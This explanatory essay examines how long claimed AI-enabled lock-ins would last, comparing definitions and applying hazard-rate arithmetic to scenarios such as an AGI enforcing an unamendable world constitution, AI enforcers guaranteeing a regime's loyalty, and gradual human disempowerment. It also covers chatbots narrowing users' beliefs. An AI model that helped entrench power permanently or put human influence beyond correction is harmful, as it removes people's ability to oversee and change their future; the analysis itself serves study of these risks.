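# The Time Horizon of Claims About AI-Enabled Lock-In

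## What a lock-in claim says

In debates about advanced AI, lock-in means a change after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain. Some researchers worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could cause lock-in. A set of values, a form of government or a distribution of power might then outlast anything in recorded history. Writers differ enormously on how long such an arrangement would last, and many give no figure. The time horizon of a lock-in claim is how long the arrangement, or its effect, would last if the claim were true.

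Suppose that in 2050 a coalition of states with overwhelming military power adopts a world constitution, forbids amendments to its main articles, and hands enforcement to AI. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The coalition trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. Military and police machines obey the constitution and defer to this AGI in disputes. The coalition stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, at many sites so that losing one does no harm. It also reloads the original from time to time to check the AGIs in daily use, which keep learning and might drift. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and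 Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

A claim that a constitution "is locked in" can turn out true or false only if it specifies a feature that persists, the probability that it does, an onset date (the date by which lock-in happens) and a duration. A complete version would be that, with a probability of at least 90 percent, the constitution's ban on amendment will hold for at least 1,000 years from 2050.

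The choice of feature matters because parts of one arrangement can have very different lifespans. The coalition might fall apart while the AGI keeps enforcing its articles, or the articles might stay the same while their interpretation changes. MacAskill focuses on values, including values that specify how they should be revised, and thinks their persistence matters much more than that of any regime or individual. How long a feature lasts also depends on how much it can change and still count as the same feature. Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, sets error bounds for this in *What is lock-in?* Its example is the Great Wall of China, which it considers the same wall after 2,600 years, although some bricks have moved. Constitutions have no agreed bound, so anyone who calls one locked in has to say how much reinterpretation would count as its end.

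The probability in a lock-in claim can mean two different things. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use the probability that a hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as chance. An analyst who gives the constitution a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years may mean that its machinery either works almost perfectly or fails early, and that she cannot tell which. In that case, lock-in may have happened in 2050 without her knowing it. Or she may mean that even the hyper-informed observer would give it a 50 percent chance, in which case the constitution is not locked in.

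### Competing definitions

MacAskill calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows. Under this definition, a feature is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. In the example, the world might have ended up under any of a great many constitutions, or none, until 2050, after which a handful of outcomes have nearly all the probability. Human extinction also counts as lock-in, and so does independent groups scattering into space in a way that makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

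This definition doesn't require anything to stay the same. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence. Either country's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still affect the long-run outcome. In an interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Finnveden gave a simpler definition, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very large amount of time. His definition does require the property itself to persist, so it fits the AI-enforced constitution better than the contest for dominance. Neither definition specifies how many years "the long run" or "a very large amount of time" is. Finnveden and colleagues come closest to giving a number with a narrower notion, global value lock-in, in which all powerful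 actors come to hold values from a much-reduced set. For this, they look for persistence over at least millions of years.

They also explain why they do not use an older definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, events that permanently destroy most of humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition is incomplete unless it specifies for whom change is almost impossible. In the example, the AGI that directs every army could presumably repeal the constitution quickly, but it will not, because its designers gave it the goal of enforcing the text. Finnveden told Future Matters that once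 engineers can build stable preferences into a system, it makes little sense to distinguish sharply between not wanting to change and being unable to. MacAskill similarly objects that rulers who could alter their society but never do are among the central cases the word ought to cover.

Ord's approach directs attention to who is trapped, which the uncertainty definition does not. *What is lock-in?* recounts that Ord separates dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to leave, those that a small group enforces on everyone else, and those that people want because they are misguided. (The last kind does not fit well with "almost impossible to change", since people who want their world could presumably change it if they came to want something else.) Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess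 from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. That distinction is needed to judge whether a lock-in would be bad, but mostly not to estimate how long it would last. Ord's phrase does not help with duration, because what is almost impossible for one generation to change may be easy for the next.

Social scientists use "lock-in" in a sense close to Ord's. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a strict form of path dependence in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach, for instance because a society has built expensive, long-lived infrastructure.

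MacAskill starts from the same idea but drops the emphasis on inaccessible alternatives. Lock-in, for MacAskill, is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, and it has no sharp boundary because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". MacAskill prefers to ask whether an effect could easily not have occurred, whether it predictably alters the expected value of the future, and whether it will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. If a tenth counts as meaningful, a constitution has to last 1,000 years if civilisation has 10,000 years left, and 100 million years if civilisation has a billion. Whether it passes therefore depends partly on facts unrelated to the constitution, such as the risk of asteroid strikes.

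Formation Research requires only that a feature stay constant, within its error bounds, from one date to a much later one, and it accepts the Pyramids of Giza, at about 4,500 years old, as an example. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* is unusual in giving a figure. It uses "lock-in" for key things about society staying in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years", and treats change over decades, centuries or millennia as the opposite, dynamism. A constitution that lasted 5,000 years and then fell would therefore be locked in by Formation Research's standard but part of a dynamic history by Karnofsky's.

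### Two meanings of "this century"

Much of this literature discusses lock-in "this century", which can mean either that lock-in begins by 2100 (an onset date) or that an arrangement lasts until 2100 (a duration). Suppose rebels overthrow the constitution of 2050 in 2101. It lasted through the end of the century, but it was never locked in on a horizon of 1,000 years. Suppose instead that the coalition adopts the constitution in 2099 and it lasts for a million years. Lock-in then began this century, although the constitution was only a year old when the century ended.

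When the writers discussed here give a timeframe, they mostly mean the onset of lock-in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends work on the values, institutions and power distributions that might be locked in during the coming century, but the effects could shape civilisation's course indefinitely. The paper describes moments of lock-in as events after which arrangements become "effectively permanent", and it gives no number of years. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, which is an estimate of how much will be settled by 2100. Reading it as a forecast about the next few decades of politics would miss nearly all of what MacAskill considers to be at stake.

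Evidence about when lock-in could begin is also poor evidence about how long it would last. MacAskill cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045. That forecast helps estimate when a coalition could set up an AI-enforced constitution, but not whether the constitution would outlast its founders.

Onset dates can be blurry too, because a regime may become stable gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps, each twice as long as the one before, add up to more than 10,000 years. If the regime has a 95 percent chance of getting through each step, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting through all ten. One could date the lock-in to the first year, to the year in which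 the leaders' hold became secure, or to some point before they took power if events had by then made their success likely. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such a case may have no sharp onset, even though the eventual outcome is highly stable.

### Hazard rate, survival and expected duration

Three quantities make statements about duration precise. One is the hazard rate, *h*, the probability per year that an arrangement still in place ends. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Zachary Elkins estimates that the hazard for constitutions peaks at about age fifteen, when roughly 27 in 1,000 end each year, and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty.

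Suppose the constitution of 2050 faces a constant hazard of 20 per 1,000, or 2 percent a year. It gets through any one year with probability 0.98 and through *T* years with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself *T* times, which is very close to

S(T) = exp(−hT).

This is the survival probability, the chance that the arrangement is still in place after *T* years. In 2100, *T* is 50, *hT* is 1, and the survival probability is about 37 percent. It falls to about 14 percent in 2150 and roughly two in a billion by 3050.

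The expected duration is the probability-weighted average time that the arrangement lasts. With a constant hazard it equals 1/h, here 50 years. A few arrangements that last much longer than the rest pull this average up. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives the median as 0.693/h, which is about 35 years here. So the constitution will more likely than not fall before its expected duration.

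A hazard that changes over time is only slightly harder to calculate with, because a series of short periods, each with its own constant rate, can approximate any changing rate. For example, the regime that doubles its security at each step halves its hazard each time, which gives it a 60 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If its hazard had stayed at the first-decade level of about 0.5 percent a year, that chance would be practically zero.

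The normal annual hazard for constitutions is somewhat uncertain because the historical figures differ. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years across all countries since 1789, which corresponds to a constant hazard of nearly 6 percent a year. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton find that only half last more than 19 years, which corresponds to about 3.6 percent a year. Yet if the hazard never rose above 2.7 percent a year, about 60 percent would still be in force at 19 years. The figures may differ in how they treat constitutions that are still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown. A fair summary is 2 to 6 percent a year, which implies an expected duration of 17 to 50 years for an ordinary constitution.

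### Why AI might make arrangements last

Those who expect AI to lengthen durations argue that it would remove the main causes of this hazard. Human institutions lose some of the meaning of their aims each time they pass them on through writing and teaching, whereas a digital system's goals can be copied exactly, and the chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Leaders also die and their successors want other things, but an AGI does not age and its operators can restore it to its original state. The size of this effect is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, which suggests that the average dictator would rule only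 four years longer without ageing. Enforcement might matter more, because many regimes fall when soldiers or police change sides. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. All of this assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend and to keep those goals from drifting, and confidence that they will varies with the time horizon.

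Threats from outside are harder to remove with technology. Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change least susceptible to technology, since rival governments with advanced AI could still attack one another. Hazards from separate causes add together, so any cause that remains limits the expected duration. If succession, drift and mutiny accounted for 1.5 percentage points of the constitution's 2 percent yearly hazard, and foreign attack for the other half point, then AI that eliminated every internal cause would raise the expected duration from 50 years to 200. For an expected duration of a million years, the coalition would also have to cut the yearly chance of a successful attack from one in 200 to one in a million.

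## The horizons in use, from years to trillions of years

Time horizons in the literature on AI and lock-in span twelve orders of magnitude. Some researchers work with a single year of data, while others describe institutions that could last for trillions of years, so a million years is a middling figure. The short horizons come mostly from people who study how chatbots affect users' beliefs. The long ones come from people who ask what could destroy an institution run by AGI and conclude that very little on Earth could.

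### Years and decades

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, warned of "value-lock", in which a language model trained on older text keeps reproducing older, less inclusive ways of describing people after social movements have changed them. This would presumably last until developers retrained or replaced the model, usually after a few years.

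Retraining models may not break lock-in. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs with added authority, and then learn again from the people they have influenced. They predict that the loop will narrow the range of views in a population and eventually lead it to settle on false ones. They examined this with a mathematical model, a simulation and a year of real conversations.

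In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. At every step each person takes a new, noisy measurement and reports an overall belief to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from the double-counted beliefs, and the error goes round again. Suppose there are N agents including the AI, the AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group becomes certain of a false answer whenever

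(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Above it, the group's confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so evidence that could correct an early mistake counts for less and less. Below it, the group finds the truth. This result describes infinite time and requires trust to stay high enough. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows, since a poll of five million strangers may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Fact-checking also counteracts the loop, but they leave open how strongly.

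The simulation used 100 agents, all run on a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", run on the same model. They took it for an expert, but it only summarised the agents' own beliefs. On every topic, opinion ended up bunched near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the agents began in two groups, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had no new evidence to weigh against the authority, so the simulation gives little evidence of how long a real population would stay bunched.

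The real conversations came from WildChat, which recorded 167,062 people using a mirror site for ChatGPT over twelve months. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from it, sorted them into a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity as the typical distance in the tree between two randomly chosen concepts. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.

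The results on retraining were more consistent. Qiu and colleagues had data on three dates when users were switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in diversity turned abruptly downwards on all three. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt turn suggests that the new version caused it. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of diversity fell with updates after the researchers controlled for time, language and other factors, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops happen. Even taken at face value, it shows only that people's messages became somewhat more alike over months. Their definition of lock-in requires the change to be irreversible, which a year of conversations can't establish.

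A more recent model treats the problem as one of delay. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study from Google DeepMind, simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant while the values that best suit their circumstances keep changing. At each step people's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards what suits their circumstances, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's record of their values. That record updates at a rate λ and is always somewhat out of date, so a persuasive assistant pulls its user back towards the user's own past. (The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of neighbours.) If circumstances change at a steady pace and neighbours change together, these rules imply that people's values trail behind by

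(1 + α/λ)/w steps.

With *w* at 0.05 and no assistant, the delay is 20 steps. An assistant with α at 0.1 and λ at 0.01 raises it to 220. The horizon depends entirely on how long a step is. The assistant adds 200 days if a step is a day and 200 years if it is a year. Either way, people still follow their circumstances, but late. Worse, an assistant whose record never updated would, after a single change in circumstances, leave its user stuck a third of the way to the new values for as long as the two stayed together. That might be a long time, because in this model people use an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an assistant's pull on its user should adapt over time.

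For government, the horizon extends to decades. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that information systems run by AGI will make short-term, emotional issues look more urgent than slow structural ones, and that within decades public institutions will lose the ability to plan for the long term independently of political demand. Once that ability falls below a critical level, rebuilding it would require investment that competes directly with AGI systems. "Decades" refers to how long the loss takes, so it is closer to an onset date than a duration. The duration of the lock-in is relative to moral change, since values stay built into systems of government after moral understanding has moved beyond them. If moral views took thirty years to change, a lock-in of forty years would qualify.

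### This century and the next thousand years

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. An observer in 2100 who knew everything that had happened by then would still be uncertain about the future's value, but the variance would, on average, be about two thirds of today's. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the value itself, would fall by only about 18 percent.

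The expected variance in the value of the future could fall by a third in very different ways. There might be a one-in-three chance that events before 2100 settle that value completely, and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing. Or events might be certain to settle one of three equally important and independent questions, such as who holds power, and leave the other two open. The estimate is therefore not the same as a one-in-three probability of lock-in. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, which leaves more than a sixth of today's variance for events like the founding of AGI-enforced institutions or the first division of resources in space.

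MacAskill chose a century because he expects the technologies that make such control possible to arrive within it. The Metaculus forecast he cites puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90 percent. The estimate has no separate figure for how long the effects last, but it makes sense only if they last a very long time. A regime that lasted 1,000 years in a billion-year future would cover a millionth of that future and could hardly affect the variance unless it changed what came afterwards. The onset might even be in the past. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have achieved such control, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces a world order based on their liberal ideas.

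In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more at 5 percent. He repeated the estimate on the economics site Econlib (2008). A government that took power in the year 3000 and fell in 4000 would count. If the risk is the same in every century, the chance that such a government emerges in this one is about half a percent. Caplan called the estimate guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

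No totalitarian regime has lasted anywhere near a thousand years. Caplan pointed out in a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen, and that the Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or had been unlucky. He thought two developments could make them last much longer. First, if every government were totalitarian, or a single totalitarian government ruled the world, people would have no freer society to compare with their own. Second, technology could give rulers better surveillance, ways to engineer their citizens' behaviour, and much longer lives.

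*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, restates Caplan's figure as a 5 percent risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" within the next thousand years, and puts the risk much lower. But Caplan's estimate is for a government that lasts at least 1,000 years, which is a weaker claim than lasting forever. A world totalitarian government with a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of ending each year would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Somebody could therefore accept Caplan's 5 percent and still agree with 80,000 Hours that perpetual totalitarianism is much less likely.

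### From millions to trillions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues count a global value lock-in as permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. A lock-in that ends sooner qualifies only if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is. One example is a civilisation whose values stay fixed until it meets aliens after a billion years.

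Finnveden and colleagues use a horizon of millions of years because they think little in nature could destroy an AI civilisation sooner. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At a constant rate, that is one in a million per year, which gives humanity an expected duration of a million years. An AI civilisation would be hardier. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them, but AI could get through a few dark years on nuclear power or stored fuel. Pandemics would not affect it, and with backups at many sites, only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. A civilisation could do all this without leaving Earth or inventing anything new, which is partly why Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about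 millions of years than about longer periods.

The next limit is how long Earth stays habitable. MacAskill puts this at hundreds of millions of years, and Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that all complex-celled life will die out in one to two billion years. A cautious reading is 500 million years or more. Machines might last longer, but the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion years, which would end any civilisation that had neither spread into space nor prevented it.

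Karnofsky speaks of billions of years because he has in mind a civilisation of digital people, who would not age and would need so few resources that they could go billions of years without running short. Their rulers could run them in a virtual environment that reset itself whenever some key property changed, such as who was in charge. Karnofsky also describes futures without lock-in as billions of years of unpredictable developments, so the figure is the length of the future whether or not lock-in occurs. He uses "lock-in" for the possibility that one arrangement might last that whole time, and he is far from confident that one would.

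Over periods this long, even an unlikely lock-in has time to happen. Karnofsky observes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, while a few years under a government that wants it might be enough to make it last indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues make the same argument with a fixed yearly probability of entering a stable state. If that probability were one in 100,000 and no society ever left such a state, the chance of entering one would be 0.1 percent over a century and 99.995 percent over a million years. On these assumptions, someone who doubts that lock-in will happen this century should still expect it eventually.

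An institution would have to leave the solar system to last for trillions of years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could occupy a few neighbouring systems, close enough for messages to cross in a few years, although they think wider settlement would also be compatible with lock-in. Colonies that lost touch could carry identical copies of a procedure for settling any differences if they met again. The last stars will burn out in roughly a hundred trillion years, so an institution a trillion years old would have existed for only about 1 percent of that time. It would also be more than 70 times as old as the universe is now. Finnveden and colleagues give this as one reason for caution, since physics might work in unexpected ways on such a scale, although they consider aliens the likelier cause of an early end.

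| Length | Who uses it | What the length measures | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Qiu and colleagues | Period of observed changes in chatbot users' messages | The available data |
| Decades | *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* | Time for institutions to lose the ability to plan | The pace of institutional decline |
| This century | MacAskill, for Forethought | Onset of lasting effects | The expected arrival of AGI |
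| 1,000 years or more | Caplan | Duration of a world totalitarian government | A span far beyond any past totalitarian regime |
| At least millions of years | Finnveden and colleagues | Duration of a value lock-in that ends early | The rarity of worldwide natural disasters |
| Billions of years | Karnofsky | Duration of rulers or ideologies | The resources available to digital people |
| Trillions of years | Finnveden and colleagues | Duration of an AGI-run institution | The resources available in space |

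### Horizons without a fixed number

MacAskill's horizon, a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, is relative. He also describes the persistence he is looking for as comparable to that of extinction, but how long extinction's effects last depends on the feature in question. Humans would presumably never return, but our region of the cosmos would be much less likely to stay empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived, another species would build a civilisation while Earth was still habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region at around 50 percent. On those odds, it would stay empty only about a quarter of the time.

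Finnveden and colleagues also use a relative horizon, arguing that AGI-based institutions could faithfully pursue almost any set of values until something outside stops them or the values themselves imply that they should stop. This means that, unless an institution's values call for stopping, the hazard from internal causes is practically zero and only outside threats limit its expected duration. The same institution would last ten years on average if rivals had a 10 percent chance of destroying it each year, and a billion years if its only threat were aliens with a yearly chance of one in a billion. Finnveden and colleagues therefore apply their figure of millions of years to an institution with enough military and economic dominance to defend itself.

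Other writers use open-ended terms. "Indefinitely", which appears throughout this literature, can mean that an arrangement has no set end date or that it will never end. Most national constitutions are indefinite only in the first sense. Formation Research uses the phrase "a long period", which could mean the 78 years the Kim family has held power in North Korea or the thousands of years the Pyramids have stood.

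An open-ended word like "permanent" can be reasonable when an argument is about whether people would still have the means to reverse a change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. That pressure weakens as AI replaces people as workers, decision-makers and companions. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, needs its citizens less. The paper argues that the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. This reasoning implies no particular number of years because it does not depend on any one regime surviving. AI-run companies and governments could replace one another every decade while humans remained powerless. But the argument supports "permanent" only if nothing else could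 restore human influence, such as AI systems choosing to hand it back.

Horizons can also be measured in generations of AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help it trample on other countries. Because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, each system would have to refuse to help create one that lacked the guarantee. If every handover from one generation to the next worked, the guarantee would last indefinitely. If each had a 99 percent chance of working, the guarantee would have an even chance of surviving 69 handovers. That would take 69 years with a new generation every year, but less than six years with one every month. The paper acknowledges that steering AI reliably across many generations would be even harder than steering a single system. It also warns that the same technique could lock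 in malicious principles.

Finally, people can choose a horizon in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is about long-lasting deals, such as one between the United States and China to share future resources before either knows which will come out ahead. In its main example, each side has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each tenfold increase matters equally to them, that gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. They have to agree before the winner is clear, because after that the deal loses its appeal to the stronger side. Enforcement is the main difficulty. One suggestion for making such deals more modest is to give them an expiry date. An AI that enforced a fifty-year treaty perfectly would let it lapse on schedule, which is the second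 kind of ending that Finnveden and colleagues allow for.

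## How the horizon decides what counts as locked in

A fifty-year treaty that an AI enforces perfectly is locked in for anyone planning the next fifty years, and a brief episode for anyone thinking about the next million. A simple test makes this precise. An arrangement is locked in for a horizon of *T* years at confidence *p* if the probability that it survives *T* years is at least *p*. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the survival probability is exp(−hT), so the arrangement passes when

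h ≤ −ln(p)/T.

At 90 percent confidence, −ln(p) is about 0.105, so over 1,000 years the yearly hazard can be at most 0.105 divided by 1,000, or roughly 1 in 10,000. The table gives the highest yearly hazard allowed at three levels of confidence.

| Horizon | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years (2050 to 2100) | 1.4% | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 0.94% | 0.14% | 0.014% |
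| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 1 in 9.5 trillion | 1 in 99.5 trillion |

An arrangement with a constant hazard counts as locked in at 90 percent confidence only if its expected duration is at least about 9.5 times the horizon. Raising the confidence from 90 to 99 percent makes the limit on the hazard about ten times stricter, while extending the horizon from 1,000 years to a million makes it a thousand times stricter. People who disagree about whether something is locked in should probably compare their horizons before their confidence levels.

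An ordinary constitution has a 2 to 6 percent chance of ending each year, so it meets a 90 percent threshold for survival only over horizons of two to five years. Even with every internal threat removed, the constitution of 2050 would fall short of that threshold for the end of the century if foreign attack still had a 0.5 percent chance of ending it each year, because it would have a 78 percent chance of reaching 2100.

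Suppose the coalition deals with most foreign threats too, and the total hazard falls to 1 in 10,000 a year. The constitution then has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving to 2100 and a 90 percent chance of surviving to 3050, but its chance of lasting a million years is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So under the same assumptions about the AGI, the armies and the text, it is locked in by the thousand-year standard that Caplan used for totalitarian governments, but not by the standard of at least millions of years in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, or by the billions of years that Karnofsky has in mind.

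At 90 percent confidence, this constitution counts as locked in over horizons of up to 1,054 years, or from 2050 to 3104. Because the hazard is constant, the risk of failure does not rise in 3104. An observer who found the constitution still in force that year would be 90 percent confident that it would last another 1,054 years. A horizon therefore needs a starting date as well as a length.

### Horizons relative to civilisation's lifespan

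MacAskill's horizon is relative, a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, so whether a regime counts as locked in depends on how long civilisation lasts. A 300-year regime takes up 60 percent of the life of a civilisation that lasts 500 years, but 0.00003 percent of the life of one that lasts a billion. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds the condition "assuming that is a long time", which would presumably rule out the 500-year civilisation. But applying this condition again requires an absolute number for what counts as a long time.

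The fraction is also ambiguous when civilisation's lifespan is uncertain. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to last 500 years or a billion years. The 300-year regime would take up 60 percent of civilisation's life in the first case and almost none in the second, which averages to about 30 percent. But civilisation's expected lifespan is about 500 million years, and 300 years is less than a millionth of that. MacAskill's wording, that effects should last "in expectation" for a meaningful fraction, fits both calculations. Dividing by the expected lifespan suits MacAskill's purpose better, because the essay is about the value of the whole future, and nearly all of that future lies in the billion-year case.

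*AGI and Lock-in* uses the strictest relative horizon, under which a permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Let *h* be the yearly chance that people repeal or overthrow the constitution, and *c* the yearly chance that civilisation itself ends. If both are constant, the probability that the constitution lasts to the end is

c/(c + h).

With *h* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at 1 in 1,000, this probability is 91 percent, so the constitution counts as permanent at 90 percent confidence, even though the civilisation can expect to last only 1,000 more years. With *c* at one in a million, the rate implied by Ord's estimate of natural risks, the probability falls to 1 percent. A programme that protected humanity from disasters would therefore change the constitution's classification from permanent to temporary, even if the constitution itself stayed the same. This makes a relative horizon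 a poor measure of how hard an arrangement would be to remove, though it is a good measure of how much of the future the arrangement would occupy.

The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes a definition from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, under which a changed state is irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural recovery would take significantly longer than the climate took to reach that state. Most aspects of the climate change caused by carbon dioxide meet this definition because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

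This definition usefully states its time scale, but it does not transfer well to institutions. A constitution that took two years to draft and lasted twenty would count as irreversible. If AI let people set up institutions in months instead of decades, more of them would count as irreversible without any of them lasting longer. The panel's definition also considers only natural recovery, which makes sense for an atmosphere, but constitutions mostly end because people decide to replace them.

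### Why longer horizons need broader descriptions

A claim about lock-in can concern something as small as one person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper on AI systems that influence what their users want, applies the term to a person "unnaturally kept" with particular preferences during an interaction with an AI. Something this narrow can plausibly stay fixed for an hour or a year. Claims about longer periods are usually easier to defend if they are about something broader.

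The next table describes the order of 2050 in five ways, each broader than the one before. The hazards are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Yearly hazard | Survives to 2100 | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition's first leader is in office | 1 in 10 | 0.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| The coalition governs | 1 in 100 | 61% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
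| The constitution is in force | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 90% | practically 0 |
| The constitution's values guide whoever governs | 1 in 1 million | 99.995% | 99.9% | 37% |
| AI runs the government in some form | 1 in 100 million | over 99.999% | 99.999% | 99% |

On these numbers, anyone who wants to claim lock-in for a million years at 90 percent confidence can claim only that some AI-run order will exist, not that its leader, coalition, constitution or even values will last. In general, if a broad description covers every situation that a narrower one covers, the broad feature cannot end before the narrow one, so it is at least as likely to survive to any horizon.

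MacAskill uses boom-and-bust cycles to show that a definition of lock-in is too restrictive if it requires society to stay in one state. Suppose an economy has a 1-in-5 chance each year of switching between boom and bust, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving the pattern altogether. Booms and busts each last about five years on average, so neither is locked in for even a decade. But the cycle as a whole has at least a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, so by that standard it is locked in for that long.

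In a footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a strict and a looser version of lock-in mathematically. The strict version is an "absorbing state", which a system has no chance of leaving once it has entered. The looser version is a region of many states, and the system can keep moving between them as long as it stays inside the region.

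However, nothing limits how large the region can be. In another footnote, MacAskill imagines a common-sense utopia that persists for thousands of years. Few people would call it locked in, since its inhabitants might change their laws and customs all the time. But if we describe it only as a world where most people live well, it is a single persisting state. *What is lock-in?* counts the Earth's temperature and the concept of work as lock-ins, though neutral ones that Formation Research is not trying to change. By the same reasoning, the existence of some government somewhere is locked in over almost any horizon in which people exist.

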